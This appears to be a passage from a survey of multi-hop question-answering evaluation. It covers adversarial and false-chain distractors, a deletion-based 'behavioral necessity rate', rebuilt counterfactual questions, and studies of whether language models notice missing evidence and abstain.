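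The stronger evidence for MuSiQue comes from pair scoring, which cut the single-paragraph model's score to almost zero. But Tao and colleagues found that models from 2026 can still answer many MuSiQue questions when a supporting paragraph is removed.

### Adding a rival answer

Researchers can also keep the old questions and add evidence for a competing answer, as Jiang and Bansal did when they copied a paragraph and changed a company's headquarters in it from Mumbai to Delhi. Their program chose each fake answer from words whose vectors were similar to the real answer's, so that the two answers would be of a similar kind.

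The recurrent baseline's errors suggest that its score fell on these contexts because the fake answers misled it, rather than because changing the text disrupted it in general. On questions it had previously answered correctly, 96.3% of its new wrong answers overlapped with an added paragraph. Jiang and Bansal also read 50 of the altered contexts and found none in which the fake answer was valid.

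A version of the baseline that also learned to mark the supporting sentences did better, though its score still fell from 43.12 to 34.00. After training on altered contexts, it scored 44.65 on them, almost the same as on the original ones. It may have learned to connect the paragraphs or just to recognize the program's fakes. Doubling the number of fakes lowered its score by only about another point, but they came from the same program, so this result doesn't show which it learned.

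This method cannot fix some questions. For "Who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut?", one paragraph names the director, mentions her debut and lists the producers. A rival paragraph that matched the whole description would contradict the true answer, and one that did not would be easy to reject. Jiang and Bansal advise question writers to keep the last step general. For example, "What government position" fits many people, but a question about who received a particular vote in 1992 matches only one sentence.

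### Adding a complete false chain

By 2024, the altered copies no longer lowered the scores of language models that had not trained on HotpotQA. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) tested three such models on 2,000 of Jiang and Bansal's examples. Llama-2-13B went from 50.3 to 51.7 F1, Llama-2-70B went from 53.9 to 54.6, and Mixtral-8x7B stayed at 58.0.

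Even so, the models still appeared to take shortcuts. On a set of questions with human-checked sub-questions, Llama-2-13B got at least one of the two sub-questions wrong in about a fifth of the cases where its final answer was correct. It also scored 44.2 F1 on HotpotQA questions without the paragraph that supplies the bridge entity, compared with 68.7 on a set with complete contexts.

Bhuiya and colleagues suspected that the old fakes were too isolated, because they shared no entity with other paragraphs. They therefore generated two linked paragraphs that lead to a wrong answer. One question asks how many people the arena can seat where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played their home games. The method has three steps:

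1. Find a detail in a sub-question that can change without making it nonsensical, here the word "home".
2. Replace it with a plausible alternative, here "playoff".
3. Have GPT-4 write one paragraph that answers the altered first sub-question and another that continues from that answer.

The first fake paragraph places the team's playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena, and the second gives that arena 4,500 seats. The real paragraphs lead to the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which has 3,677 seats. Each fake replaces an ordinary distractor, so the context still has ten paragraphs.

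| Model | Original context, F1 | With fake paragraphs, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 |

GPT-4, on a smaller sample, lost 7 points with two fake paragraphs and 14 with four.

To test whether the links mattered, Bhuiya and colleagues compared paragraphs from the same false chain with paragraphs from different ones. Llama-2-13B lost 15 points with the connected paragraphs and 7 with the unconnected ones. Llama-2-70B and Mixtral also lost slightly more with the connected paragraphs, while GPT-3.5 lost about as much either way. Bhuiya and colleagues also tried false paragraphs based only on the second sub-question, which resemble the answer paragraph but offer no chain. All the language models did better with these than with the false chains,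 while Longformer did worse.

These comparisons suggest that a drop in accuracy does not always mean a model skipped a step. A model that answers "4,500" may have followed the false chain from the team to Maple Leaf Arena and from there to its capacity. It would then have made two hops, and its error would be overlooking the difference between "home" and "playoff". If connected fakes lower accuracy more than unconnected ones, the most likely reason is that the models were following connections.

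A difference of one word can also mislead people. In the user study, five participants saw only the relevant sentences, real and fake, and chose from four or five options. Individually they were right 70.6% of the time, and their pooled answers scored 84.6%. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the fakes do not affect people. The study had no group that answered without the fakes, so it can't show how much the fakes lowered the scores.

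### A false turn at every hop

A single false chain tests only the hop where it departs from the true one. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) generates several false chains that diverge at different hops. It also replaces the entities in the true chain with counterfactual ones, so that a model can't answer from memory.

For a question with N hops, a language model writes N false chains, and chain j leaves the correct path at hop j. Suppose that, in an invented world, Billy Giles died in Turin, Turin belongs to Piedmont, and Piedmont uses the florin. One false chain might start from the city where Giles was born and lead to another currency. A second would accept Turin but go wrong at the region, and a third would go wrong only at the currency. Chain j has N − j + 1 hops of its own, so together the chains add

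N(N + 1)/2

false hops, which is 3 for a two-hop question, 6 for three hops and 10 for four. In *CRiT-QA*, the added paragraphs cover these hops.

If the chains work as intended, a model that ignores the requirement at any hop has to guess between at least two paths. It can still guess right, so a correct answer is imperfect evidence that the model applied every requirement.

Yun and colleagues report that language models do substantially worse on CRiT-QA than on standard datasets. CRiT-QA's contexts combine two changes, invented facts and false turns. A model might follow every hop but substitute a remembered fact for an invented one, or it might accept the invented facts but take a false turn. Telling these failures apart would require contexts with only one of the two changes.

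Serbanescu, Alavi and colleagues introduced FalseCoTQA in 2025. It also adds false chains grounded in existing knowledge. Tao and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 300 FalseCoTQA questions derived from MuSiQue. The models averaged 63.8% accuracy, compared with 87.4% on a larger sample of ordinary MuSiQue questions.

### Harder is not the same as more dependent

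Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, 40 by connecting the facts and 40 by a shortcut. Adding new distractors reduces the total to 60. If the distractors blocked 20 shortcuts, the model still connects the facts in 40 of its 60 correct answers. If they instead confused it on 20 questions where it had been connecting the facts, it does so in only 20. Accuracy is 60% either way, so the drop shows that the distractors affected the model, but not which correct answers they removed or how the model reached the rest.

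Stable accuracy also does not show that a model is reasoning properly. The Llama models stayed accurate when given the altered copies from 2019, but complete false chains still misled them.

Tao and colleagues make the same objection to adversarial distractors, and their results show that a harder question does not always depend more on its supporting facts. They tested models on FalseCoTQA and on 300 HotpotQA questions with the false chains of Bhuiya and colleagues, deleting one supporting fact at a time. They then calculated the behavioral necessity rate (BNR), the share of these deletions after which a model no longer gives the correct answer it gave with the full context.

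| Dataset | Accuracy, full context | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8% | 43.5% |
| HotpotQA with false chains | 87.8% | 48.9% |

FalseCoTQA was much harder for the three models, but their correct answers depended slightly less on the annotated facts. The 2026 models were highly accurate despite the false chains that had lowered GPT-4's performance by up to 14 points, but the BNR was still well above the 16.6% for ordinary HotpotQA questions. Small differences between these results mean little because the samples differ.

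Both rates are below 50%, so the models usually kept the right answer when a supposedly necessary fact was missing. The false chains may also have raised the rates, because each deletion broke the true chain but left the false one complete. A model that had first answered by a shortcut could then switch to the false chain, and the deleted fact would count as necessary even though the model had never used it.

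## Do current models still answer after a supporting fact is deleted?

In most cases, current models still answer correctly after a supporting fact is deleted. Tao and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max questions from five datasets, then removed the supporting facts one at a time and asked again. On HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, between 73% and 83% of the correct answers stayed correct after a typical deletion. When the researchers rebuilt 790 of the MuSiQue questions, only about 6% of the correct answers stayed correct.

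### Computing the rate

The behavioral necessity rate covers only the questions that a model answers correctly with the full context. Let I⁺ be the set of these questions and H_i the set of supporting facts for question i. D_ih is 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without fact h, and 0 if it does not. Then

BNR = (1/|I⁺|) Σ_{i ∈ I⁺} (1/|H_i|) Σ_{h ∈ H_i} (1 − D_ih).

For each question, the inner sum gives the share of deletions that stopped the model from giving its answer. The outer sum averages these shares over the questions. The table gives invented results for three questions.

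| Question | Supporting facts | Answer with full context | Deletions that lose the answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | Right | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second | 4 | Right | 1 | 1/4 |
| Third | 2 | Wrong | – | Not counted |

The BNR is (1/2 + 1/4) / 2, or 37.5%. Pooling the six deletions would give 2/6, or 33%, because the second question would then count twice as much as the first. The third question is excluded because the model did not answer it correctly even before any deletion.

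A model that always skips to the last fact would still have a BNR of about 41% on the 790 MuSiQue questions. It loses its answer only when that fact is deleted, which is one deletion in two for a two-hop question, one in three for a three-hop question and one in four for a four-hop question. The set has 430 two-hop, 244 three-hop and 116 four-hop questions.

For MuSiQue, Tao and colleagues deleted a whole supporting paragraph each time. For HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, they deleted only the annotated sentences from one article. They instructed the models to answer from the passages and output only the answer, which left no explicit way to report missing information. A language model then graded each response against the reference answer without seeing the context, and partly correct responses counted as wrong.

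### The matched control

As a control, Tao and colleagues deleted a similar amount of background text, which shows how often an answer changes after any deletion or because the model ran a second time. On MuSiQue, the deleted text had to come from outside all the supporting paragraphs, and its length had to be within 5 tokens or 5% of the supporting paragraph's length, whichever was larger. The text could come from several places, so the control matches the amount of text removed but not its position.

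The table gives percentages averaged over the three models. The first three columns show accuracy on all the questions, while BNR is calculated only on those that a model answered correctly with the full context.

| Dataset | Full context | Control | One fact deleted | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
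| FalseCoTQA | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 | 43.5 |
| Plausible Distractors | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

The last two rows are the datasets with added false chains. The MuSiQue row covers 790 questions, and each of the other rows covers 300. The three models had similar BNRs, differing by at most about seven points on any dataset.

Control accuracy is close to full-context accuracy, but an average can hide answers that change in both directions, so it is better to track the answers that were correct at first. On MuSiQue, 96.6% to 97.8% of these stayed correct after a background deletion, depending on the model, compared with 73.4% to 76.3% after a supporting paragraph was deleted. About 3% of the initially correct answers are therefore lost to run-to-run variation or general sensitivity to deletion. This is roughly a tenth of the losses that BNR counts on MuSiQue. The remaining 21 to 23 points depend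 on which text is missing.

### Answers that survive without their source

Weak distractors alone cannot explain these results. Every HotpotQA question has two supporting facts, so a model that ignored the first and read the answer from the second would have a BNR of 50%. The three models averaged 16.6%. Even if they lost answers only when the fact containing the answer was deleted, they would still have answered correctly after about two thirds of those deletions. The same calculation for MuSiQue gives about one third.

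Models may still answer some HotpotQA questions because the answer occurs again in the rest of the article, or because they can guess the answer to a comparison question. MuSiQue has no yes/no comparison questions, and its test removes the whole paragraph, so answers that remain correct are more likely to come from memory or from copies of the fact in other paragraphs.

Such copies are common in at least some datasets. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 196 questions about long visual documents, each with 15 candidate pieces of evidence. For 47 questions (24%), an annotated piece and an unannotated one supported the same fact. Deleting only the annotated piece would leave enough context to answer the question, so a model that kept its answer would not have taken a shortcut.

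Tao and colleagues did not report a closed-book test, so their audit cannot show how much the three models remembered. Results for other models suggest it could be a lot. In *Hi-Q* (2026), a paper on rewriting search queries, GPT-5 scored 37.6 F1 on MuSiQue with no context, compared with 21.7 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5's search queries also often named bridge entities that the system had never retrieved. Such partial recall can be enough to supply the one fact missing from a chain.

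The newest models may have memorized more facts in training. *AgentHop* (2026) tests them on four-option questions about networks of scientific papers, where guessing gives 25%. Gemini-3 Pro answered 73.4% correctly without any evidence or tools and 89.1% with them, while GPT-5.4 answered 59.3% and 79.0% correctly. A low BNR for a strong model could therefore reflect memorized facts more than how the model uses the context.

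### Other audits, other survival rates

In a smaller experiment, *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) gave models the five passages that a keyword search ranked highest for each question, then removed one. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 69% to 48% on 100 HotpotQA questions. The accuracy of the much smaller Qwen-3 8B fell from 58.5% to 28.5% on 200 questions.

These models lost at least 30% and 51% of their correct answers, far more than the 16.6% in the audit by Tao and colleagues. The choice of passage probably explains part of the difference. Jain and Vedam preferred to remove a supporting passage that the model had named as one it used, while BNR averages over every supporting fact, whether or not the model used it. With only five passages, the models also had less other text to draw on.

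Jain and Vedam also removed two supporting passages together for 51 questions. Qwen-3 8B's F1 fell by 0.205 without the first passage, 0.186 without the second and 0.493 without both. For 13.7% of the questions, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. The answer to one such question is a book series, and the supporting articles are on *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. The model named the right series when either article remained, but a different series when both were removed.

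Both facts in such a question would count as unnecessary under BNR, so BNR can understate how much a model relies on the context. It would not understate multi-hop reasoning, though, because a model that can answer from either fact alone does not need to combine them.

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) also found that memory alone was much weaker than memory plus one fact. The study removed all the supporting paragraphs from HotpotQA contexts and left only the distractors. None of the six open models tested this way scored above 15.0 exact match. Exact match is stricter than the audit's grading, and the models were smaller, but the result makes it unlikely that models of this size recall most HotpotQA answers.

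The results disagree most on MuSiQue. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) tested four open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the unanswerable contexts from MuSiQue-Full. Only 18.3% to 22.4% of the correct answers reappeared, compared with 73.4% to 76.3% after the deletions by Tao and colleagues.

Two differences could explain this gap. MuSiQue-Full removes every paragraph that contains the withheld answer, while Tao and colleagues removed one annotated paragraph and left any other copies of the answer in place. The models Lei and Liu tested are also smaller and probably store fewer facts. Running both kinds of deletion on the same model would show which difference matters more. If it is the remaining copies, the 27.4% BNR on MuSiQue reflects incomplete annotation more than the models' behavior.

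Lei and Liu tried to measure how much the model relied on memory in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They found 751 cases in which the model's answer stayed the same after a deletion removed the only mention of the answer or of a bridge entity. The model could answer correctly closed-book in only 87 of them, and they conclude that recall explains few unchanged answers. But some unchanged answers may have been wrong from the start, and recalling the correct answer could not explain those. A model that remembers only the missing hop would also fail the closed-book test. The 87 cases therefore put an upper limit on full recall of correct answers but are weak evidence about partial recall.

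The audits agree on the value of a matched control. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) studies systems that rewrite retrieved text before a model reads it. Deleting the correct answer from the rewritten text lowered F1 by 37 to 65 points, while deleting other text of the same length lowered it by at most 13. The drop is much larger than in the multi-hop audit partly because each deletion removed the answer, whereas usually only one of the two supporting facts in a two-hop question contains the answer.

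### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues next tried to make every hop necessary. They illustrate their method with a question that leads from a man to his son, then to a manuscript the son wrote, and then to the museum that displays it.

The first change replaces the names in both the question and the new evidence. Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, the manuscript *River Notes* becomes *Winter Letters*, and North Museum becomes Harbor Museum. The answer is now an invented name that a model cannot have memorized. The original passages stay in the context with the original names, and the new sentences go into the passages that held the original supporting facts.

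The second change splits some facts into parts. For example, the context might list the manuscript *Winter Letters* under entry E7 of an exhibition catalogue and then give Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7, instead of placing the manuscript in Harbor Museum in a single sentence. At least half of the hops in each question, including the last, are supposed to have evidence split this way.

The third change adds complete competing paths. In the example, Evan Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which West Museum displays. A reader who looks only for a museum, or only for a manuscript by a relative of Evan Hale, now has two candidates and needs the word "son" in the question to choose between them.

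A competing path can fail at the hop it targets or sometimes at a later one. For every hop, Tao and colleagues required at least one "strict" path, which breaks the required relation only at that hop. They fixed the dataset before running any deletion tests, so they did not select questions for a high BNR. Human checkers accepted 98 of a sample of 100 rebuilt questions.

The table compares the two versions of the 790 questions. Each range covers the three models, and the last two rows give the share of initially correct answers that remained correct.

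| Measure | Original MuSiQue | Rebuilt MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, full context | 86.1–88.7% | 68.5–83.5% |
| BNR | 25.2–28.9% | 93.9–95.0% |
| Survival, supporting paragraph deleted | 73.4–76.3% | 5.7–6.2% |
| Survival, background deleted | 96.6–97.8% | 89.7–93.0% |

Mean BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. The models also became somewhat more sensitive to background deletions, but that accounts for only a few points of the increase. BNR rose by 67 to 70 points even on the questions that a given model answered correctly in both versions (482 to 599 per model), so the increase did not come from a change in which questions the models got right.

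The method had a similar effect on 81 questions from FRAMES, a dataset whose questions require combining information from several Wikipedia articles. Each model's mean BNR was 7% to 8% on the original questions and 89% to 90% on the rebuilt ones. FRAMES has no annotated hops, so a language model inferred them. BNR on the original questions may be low partly because that model misidentified some hops or because the articles repeat some facts elsewhere.

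To test long contexts, Tao and colleagues wrote 216 questions about fictional facts and scattered the evidence through documents from LongBench v2, with prompts of up to 575,000 tokens. BNR was between 96% and 98%, but the three models answered only 27% to 41% of the questions correctly, so these rates are based on fewer than 90 questions per model. In a wider test of 16 models, average accuracy ranged from 26.1% for Kimi K2.6 to 82.6% for Claude Opus 5.

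The original LongBench v2 questions depend much less on any one passage. Tao and colleagues took a sample of 100 questions and deleted a random fifth of the text three separate times. If each answer depended on one location, about 51% (0.8³) would survive all three deletions. In fact, 75% to 82% survived.

### Memory or weak distractors?

Since the rebuild makes several changes, Tao and colleagues tested them separately on 73 MuSiQue questions, having removed seven of the original 80 for faulty wording or reference answers. The table gives averages for the same three models.

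| Version | Accuracy, full context | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Rewritten evidence, no competing paths | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| With flexible paths | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| With strict paths | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| With both | 82.8% | 91.3% |

Rewriting the evidence raised BNR by 34.6 points, and adding both kinds of path raised it by another 33.4. Memory might explain the first increase and weak distractors the second, though this is uncertain.

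Given the lengths of the questions in this sample, a model that used only the last fact would have a BNR of 41%. In the original version BNR was 23.3%, so the models must have kept the right answer after at least 43% of the deletions that removed the paragraph containing it. In the rewritten version, the answer is an invented name, so deleting its paragraph should almost always make the model lose the answer. Those losses account for 41 points of the 57.9% BNR. The remaining 16.9 points must come from deletions of earlier facts, which implies that the models lost the answer after only about 29% of those deletions.

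So even with no memory of the answer, the models could usually still answer without an earlier hop. The context had one plausible path, and they could find its end without checking how it began. When both kinds of competing path were present, the same calculation suggests that the models lost the answer after about 85% of earlier-hop deletions. These figures are estimates because they assume that the questions the models answered correctly have the same mix of lengths as the whole sample.

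Renaming still does not cleanly separate memory from distractors, because it disables copies of a fact in other paragraphs as well as memory. If another paragraph in the original context repeats a fact about Alan Reed, it does not help answer a question about Evan Hale. The 34.6 points therefore combine memorized knowledge and unannotated evidence, and no version of the ablation separates them. The same step also splits the evidence, though this probably affects BNR less because a deletion removes the whole paragraph, including all the parts it holds.

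The order of the changes also matters. Suppose a model can answer a question without its first fact either by remembering that fact or by finding the only plausible answer in the text. Renaming prevents only the first, so the model can still answer and BNR does not change. Adding competing paths then raises BNR, and the whole increase is attributed to them. Adding competing paths to the unrenamed questions would show how much the order contributes, but the ablation did not test this.

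Renaming does not seem to have made the text much harder to read, since accuracy fell by less than two points. *SynthWorlds* (2025) found something similar with parallel sets of documents that differed only in whether the names were real. Models given the relevant text scored at least as well with invented names as with real ones. Without that text, they scored about 20 on the questions with real names.

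### A ready wrong answer

The competing paths may raise BNR in the same way as the false chains in the older datasets, by giving a model a wrong answer to switch to after a deletion. Suppose a model ignores the word "son" but happens to choose *Winter Letters*, so it correctly answers "Harbor Museum". After the paragraph about the son is deleted, only the nephew's path is complete, and the model answers "West Museum". If the nephew had not been in the context, the model might have kept answering "Harbor Museum" because it was the only museum available, and the same behavior would have produced a lower BNR.

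This objection applies to at most the last 33 points of the increase, because the version with rewritten evidence and no competing paths already had a BNR of 57.9%.

Accuracy with the full context also limits how often the models could have been guessing. Every hop has at least one strict competing path, so a model that ignored a relation would have to pick between at least two answers and be wrong at least half the time. With both kinds of path, the models were wrong on 17.2% of the 73 questions. If they had no other clue to the right path, they could have been guessing on at most about a third of the questions, and at most about a fifth of their correct answers would be lucky guesses. The bound is looser for the weakest of the three models on the full set of 790 questions, where it scored 68.5%.

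Another possible clue is that only the true path has its evidence split into parts. The models were not trained on these questions, so they are unlikely to have learned to use this clue, but a model trained on similar data could learn to.

With the full context, 64% to 70% of models' wrong answers exactly matched the end of a planned competing path, so these paths clearly mislead models. Tao and colleagues did not report the same count for answers given after a fact was deleted. Deleting a supporting paragraph also removes any competing text placed in it, so a competing path may not survive. Strict paths can share the paragraph they target, but flexible paths have to avoid it. How often a complete wrong path remained is therefore unknown.

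Tao and colleagues state that BNR measures whether a model's answer is still correct after a deletion, not whether the model internally used the hop. By that definition, the 94.4% is valid even if some models were drawn to the competing answer. It shows that the rebuilt questions leave very few ways to recover the right answer from incomplete evidence. It is weaker evidence that the models followed every hop when they had the full context. Their accuracy against the competing paths is better evidence of that.

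Deleting the matching part of the competing path along with the supporting fact would help separate the two explanations. If the models still failed to give their original answers when the context contained no complete path, a competing path to a wrong answer could not be the reason.

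## Do current models notice that evidence is missing?

Current models often fail to notice that evidence is missing, and sometimes they notice and answer anyway. Zhang and colleagues replaced one supporting passage for multi-hop questions and told 39 models to say "I don't know" if the text was insufficient. The models still answered between 20% and 86% of the questions. In the deletion audit by Tao and colleagues, the models had no way to report missing evidence, so their answers could not show whether they had noticed it.

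### Three responses to an incomplete context

Suppose the context for the Billy Giles question lacks the paragraph that places Belfast in Northern Ireland. A model can abstain. It can say that the text does not give Belfast's location, then answer from memory that the city is in Northern Ireland, which uses the pound sterling. Or it can answer "pound sterling" as if the text supported every step. The last two responses get the same answer score, but only the first of those two shows that the model noticed the missing evidence.

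Whether the open answer counts as a failure depends on what the researcher asked for. It is a success by the standard of *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which the ideal model answers correctly if the text and its own knowledge together are enough, and otherwise abstains. Zhang and colleagues would count it as a failure, because their instructions allow only the text and their grader counts any concrete answer as an answer, even if a disclaimer comes first.

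The prompt's instructions also affect how models handle missing evidence. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B three-part questions with reference text that covered one, two or all three parts. One question asked whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough. When the prompt only supplied the text, Claude made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama about 90%. A short instruction to answer only from the text and say what it didn't cover reduced these rates to 0% and 6%.

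With a stricter grading model, the rates were 85% and 93% without the instruction and 2% and 9% with it, so the effect does not depend on the grader. But the study has only 30 cases, and each part of a question can be answered separately. It shows that models can avoid unsupported answers when a whole topic is missing, which is easier than detecting a missing link in a chain.

### What makes a context sufficient

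Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. A rater can therefore judge sufficiency from the question and context alone, without a reference answer. This also means a context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is wrong.

A model answering a multi-hop question may combine facts from the text but must not invent a connection between them. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born unless the context also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

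Joren and colleagues labeled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, then looked for an automatic rater that agreed with their labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions and one worked example, matched 93.0% of the labels. Checking whether the reference answer appeared in the context matched 80.9%.

The same rater labeled 55.4% of MuSiQue contexts insufficient. This is surprising because the 500 sampled questions came from the answerable version of the dataset, which supplies all the supporting paragraphs. The 93.0% was measured on 115 hand-labeled pairs from other datasets, so it may not apply to MuSiQue. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) used the same rating method with GPT-4o, which was right on only 64.9% of contexts for MuSiQue's answerable questions. The rater probably labeled many complete contexts insufficient because it failed to follow the chain of reasoning.

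One of the best-known results of Joren and colleagues is that leading models answer correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context is insufficient. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o answered correctly on 61.4% of the contexts labeled insufficient. If the rater often applied that label by mistake, the context fully supported many of these answers.

The hand-labeled pairs give more reliable results, but the sample is small. On the 52 pairs with insufficient contexts, the five models tested, all from 2024, abstained 50% to 73% of the time, answered wrongly 15% to 40% of the time and answered correctly 8% to 23% of the time. Even the model with the highest abstention rate answered about a quarter of these questions.

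Some correct answers were lucky guesses between two options, and others came from memory. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model has to supply the last hop from memory.

Related text may also make a model more likely to answer. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report that, in the same study, Google's Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The two figures cover different sets of questions. Those with insufficient context may be harder, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

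### Naming the missing piece

Jain and Garimella tried to improve sufficiency judgments by having a model state what is missing before the context is labeled. A small Llama model first makes five separate attempts to identify the missing information. A program converts the five statements into vectors and keeps the one with the highest average similarity to the others. GPT-4o then looks for that information in the context. The label is "sufficient" if GPT-4o finds it and "insufficient" if it does not.

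The five attempts are necessary because a model's judgment can change from one attempt to the next. According to one passage, Metallica's earnings rose to $43.1 million in 2004, thanks to a tour. When asked whether this was enough to tell how much the band earned from the tour, the same model answered yes in one attempt and no in another.

The table compares the percentage of correct labels with that of two simpler methods. The first is to ask GPT-4o directly whether the context is sufficient. The second is to ask a model to either answer the question or declare it unanswerable, and to count an answer as a judgment of "sufficient".

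| Dataset | Direct judgment | Answer or abstain | Name and verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 87.8 | 85.9 | 89.3 |
| MuSiQue-Full | 59.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

About half of the contexts in MuSiQue-Full are sufficient, so a model that always gave the same label would score about 50%. Direct judgment scores less than ten points higher. Even the method that reaches 72.1% would label both contexts of a pair correctly only about half the time if its errors were independent.

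Before the test, Jain and Garimella removed every question that GPT-4o could answer closed-book, since a model that has memorized a fact may not detect that it is missing from the context. This eliminated 69% of the questions in HotpotQA, 55% in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 38% in MuSiQue. Some of these answers must have been lucky guesses, but the rates suggest that memory could explain many of the questions that models still answer correctly after evidence is deleted.

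The new method did much worse than direct judgment on two datasets. It scored 57.6% against 78.1% on FaithEval, a test of faithfulness to the context, and about 13 points lower on SQuAD 2.0. One FaithEval question asks who owns the rail lines in Victoria, Australia. The dataset's builders had deleted the words "government-owned", but the text still listed the companies that ran the trains. GPT-4o inferred that these companies owned the lines and classified the context as sufficient.

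When Jain and Garimella told GPT-4o to accept only explicit statements, accuracy rose to 90.2% on FaithEval and from 69.5% to 84.1% on SQuAD 2.0. Some apparent failures to notice missing evidence may therefore be disagreements about how much a reader may infer. They report results with the strict instruction only for these two datasets. Multi-hop questions always require some inference, so a rule against all inference would be too strict for them.

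### Detecting a gap and answering anyway

A model can note in its written reasoning that information is missing and still answer the question. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and abstention separately. A grading model checked whether the reasoning identified that information was missing, and then whether the final answer was an abstention. The questions included mathematics problems with a premise removed, exam questions and medical cases.

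The table gives the percentage of incomplete questions on which each model detected the gap and the percentage on which it abstained. The models are a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

| Version | DeepSeek detects | DeepSeek abstains | Qwen detects | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.3 | 18.6 | 52.9 | 21.1 |
| Prompted to check first | 56.5 | 52.7 | 72.8 | 65.8 |
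| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7 | 52.7 | 69.4 | 63.6 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |

The original models abstained on only about 40% of the questions where they had detected a gap. Prompting them to check for and report missing information raised this rate to at least 90%. They had therefore failed to act on the gaps they noticed largely because of how they were instructed.

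Gu and colleagues propose Judge-Then-Solve, which trains a model to write a verdict on whether the question is answerable before it starts to solve it. If the verdict is negative, the model has to stop and abstain. The training rewards it for following this format, for matching its final response to its verdict, and for answering or abstaining correctly. Detection and abstention then agree almost perfectly, as expected from a model trained to stop after a negative verdict. However, Qwen detected hardly more gaps than with the prompt alone.

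The training also reduced performance on complete questions. DeepSeek answered 92.4% of them instead of 100%, and its share of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8%. Qwen's share of correct answers fell from 97.5% to 93.4%.

Gu and colleagues did not test multi-hop reading comprehension, so the gap may be a different size there. But because it may exist there too, researchers running deletion tests cannot conclude that a model judged the remaining text sufficient just because it kept its answer after a fact was removed.

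### Pairs of sufficient and insufficient contexts

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two errors. Over-answering is giving any answer, right or wrong, when given the insufficient context, and over-abstention is saying "I don't know" when given the sufficient one. Of the 39 models, 35 over-answered much more often than they over-abstained, averaged across the four question sets.

Longer reasoning usually made over-answering worse. Twelve of the Qwen models have a "thinking" mode that writes out extended reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues count each mode as a separate model. On the multi-hop questions, 11 of the 12 over-answered more with thinking turned on. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate rose from 41.3% to 79.1%. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B, whose rate fell from 47.0% to 32.2%. One possible reason for the increase is that reinforcement learning typically rewards correct answers and treats not answering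 as an error, which encourages a model to keep trying.

In all but two cases, the models over-answered more on the multi-hop set than on the single-hop set. This may be because a missing link is harder to notice than a missing answer, but the two sets also differ in how carefully people checked them.

For the single-hop set and a set based on counterfactual facts, a language model rewrote each passage to remove the answer. Two graduate students checked the results and kept 762 and 791 of 1,000, respectively. For the multi-hop set, a program replaced a randomly chosen supporting passage with an irrelevant one, and all 1,000 contexts remained in the test. According to the paper's appendix, people verified every evaluation example, but the appendix describes a procedure only for the rewritten ones.

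The rejection rates for rewritten passages do not apply to replaced ones. Earlier work on HotpotQA gives a better estimate of the likely error. Min and colleagues judged that 34% of bridge questions had redundant evidence or needed only one hop, so the paragraph with the answer was enough. A random replacement leaves that paragraph in place half the time. By this estimate, about 17% of the supposedly insufficient contexts for bridge questions still support the answer, so it is not a mistake for a model to answer in those cases.

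### Training models to abstain on partial evidence

Adding "I don't know" answers to the training data can fail to make a model abstain more often. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, after changing the answer to "I don't know" for 400 whose contexts their rater had labeled insufficient. The model's abstention rate on test questions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The other 1,600 examples still trained the model to answer. The 400 changed examples came from the answerable version of MuSiQue, so many of them may have taught the model to abstain when the evidence was complete.

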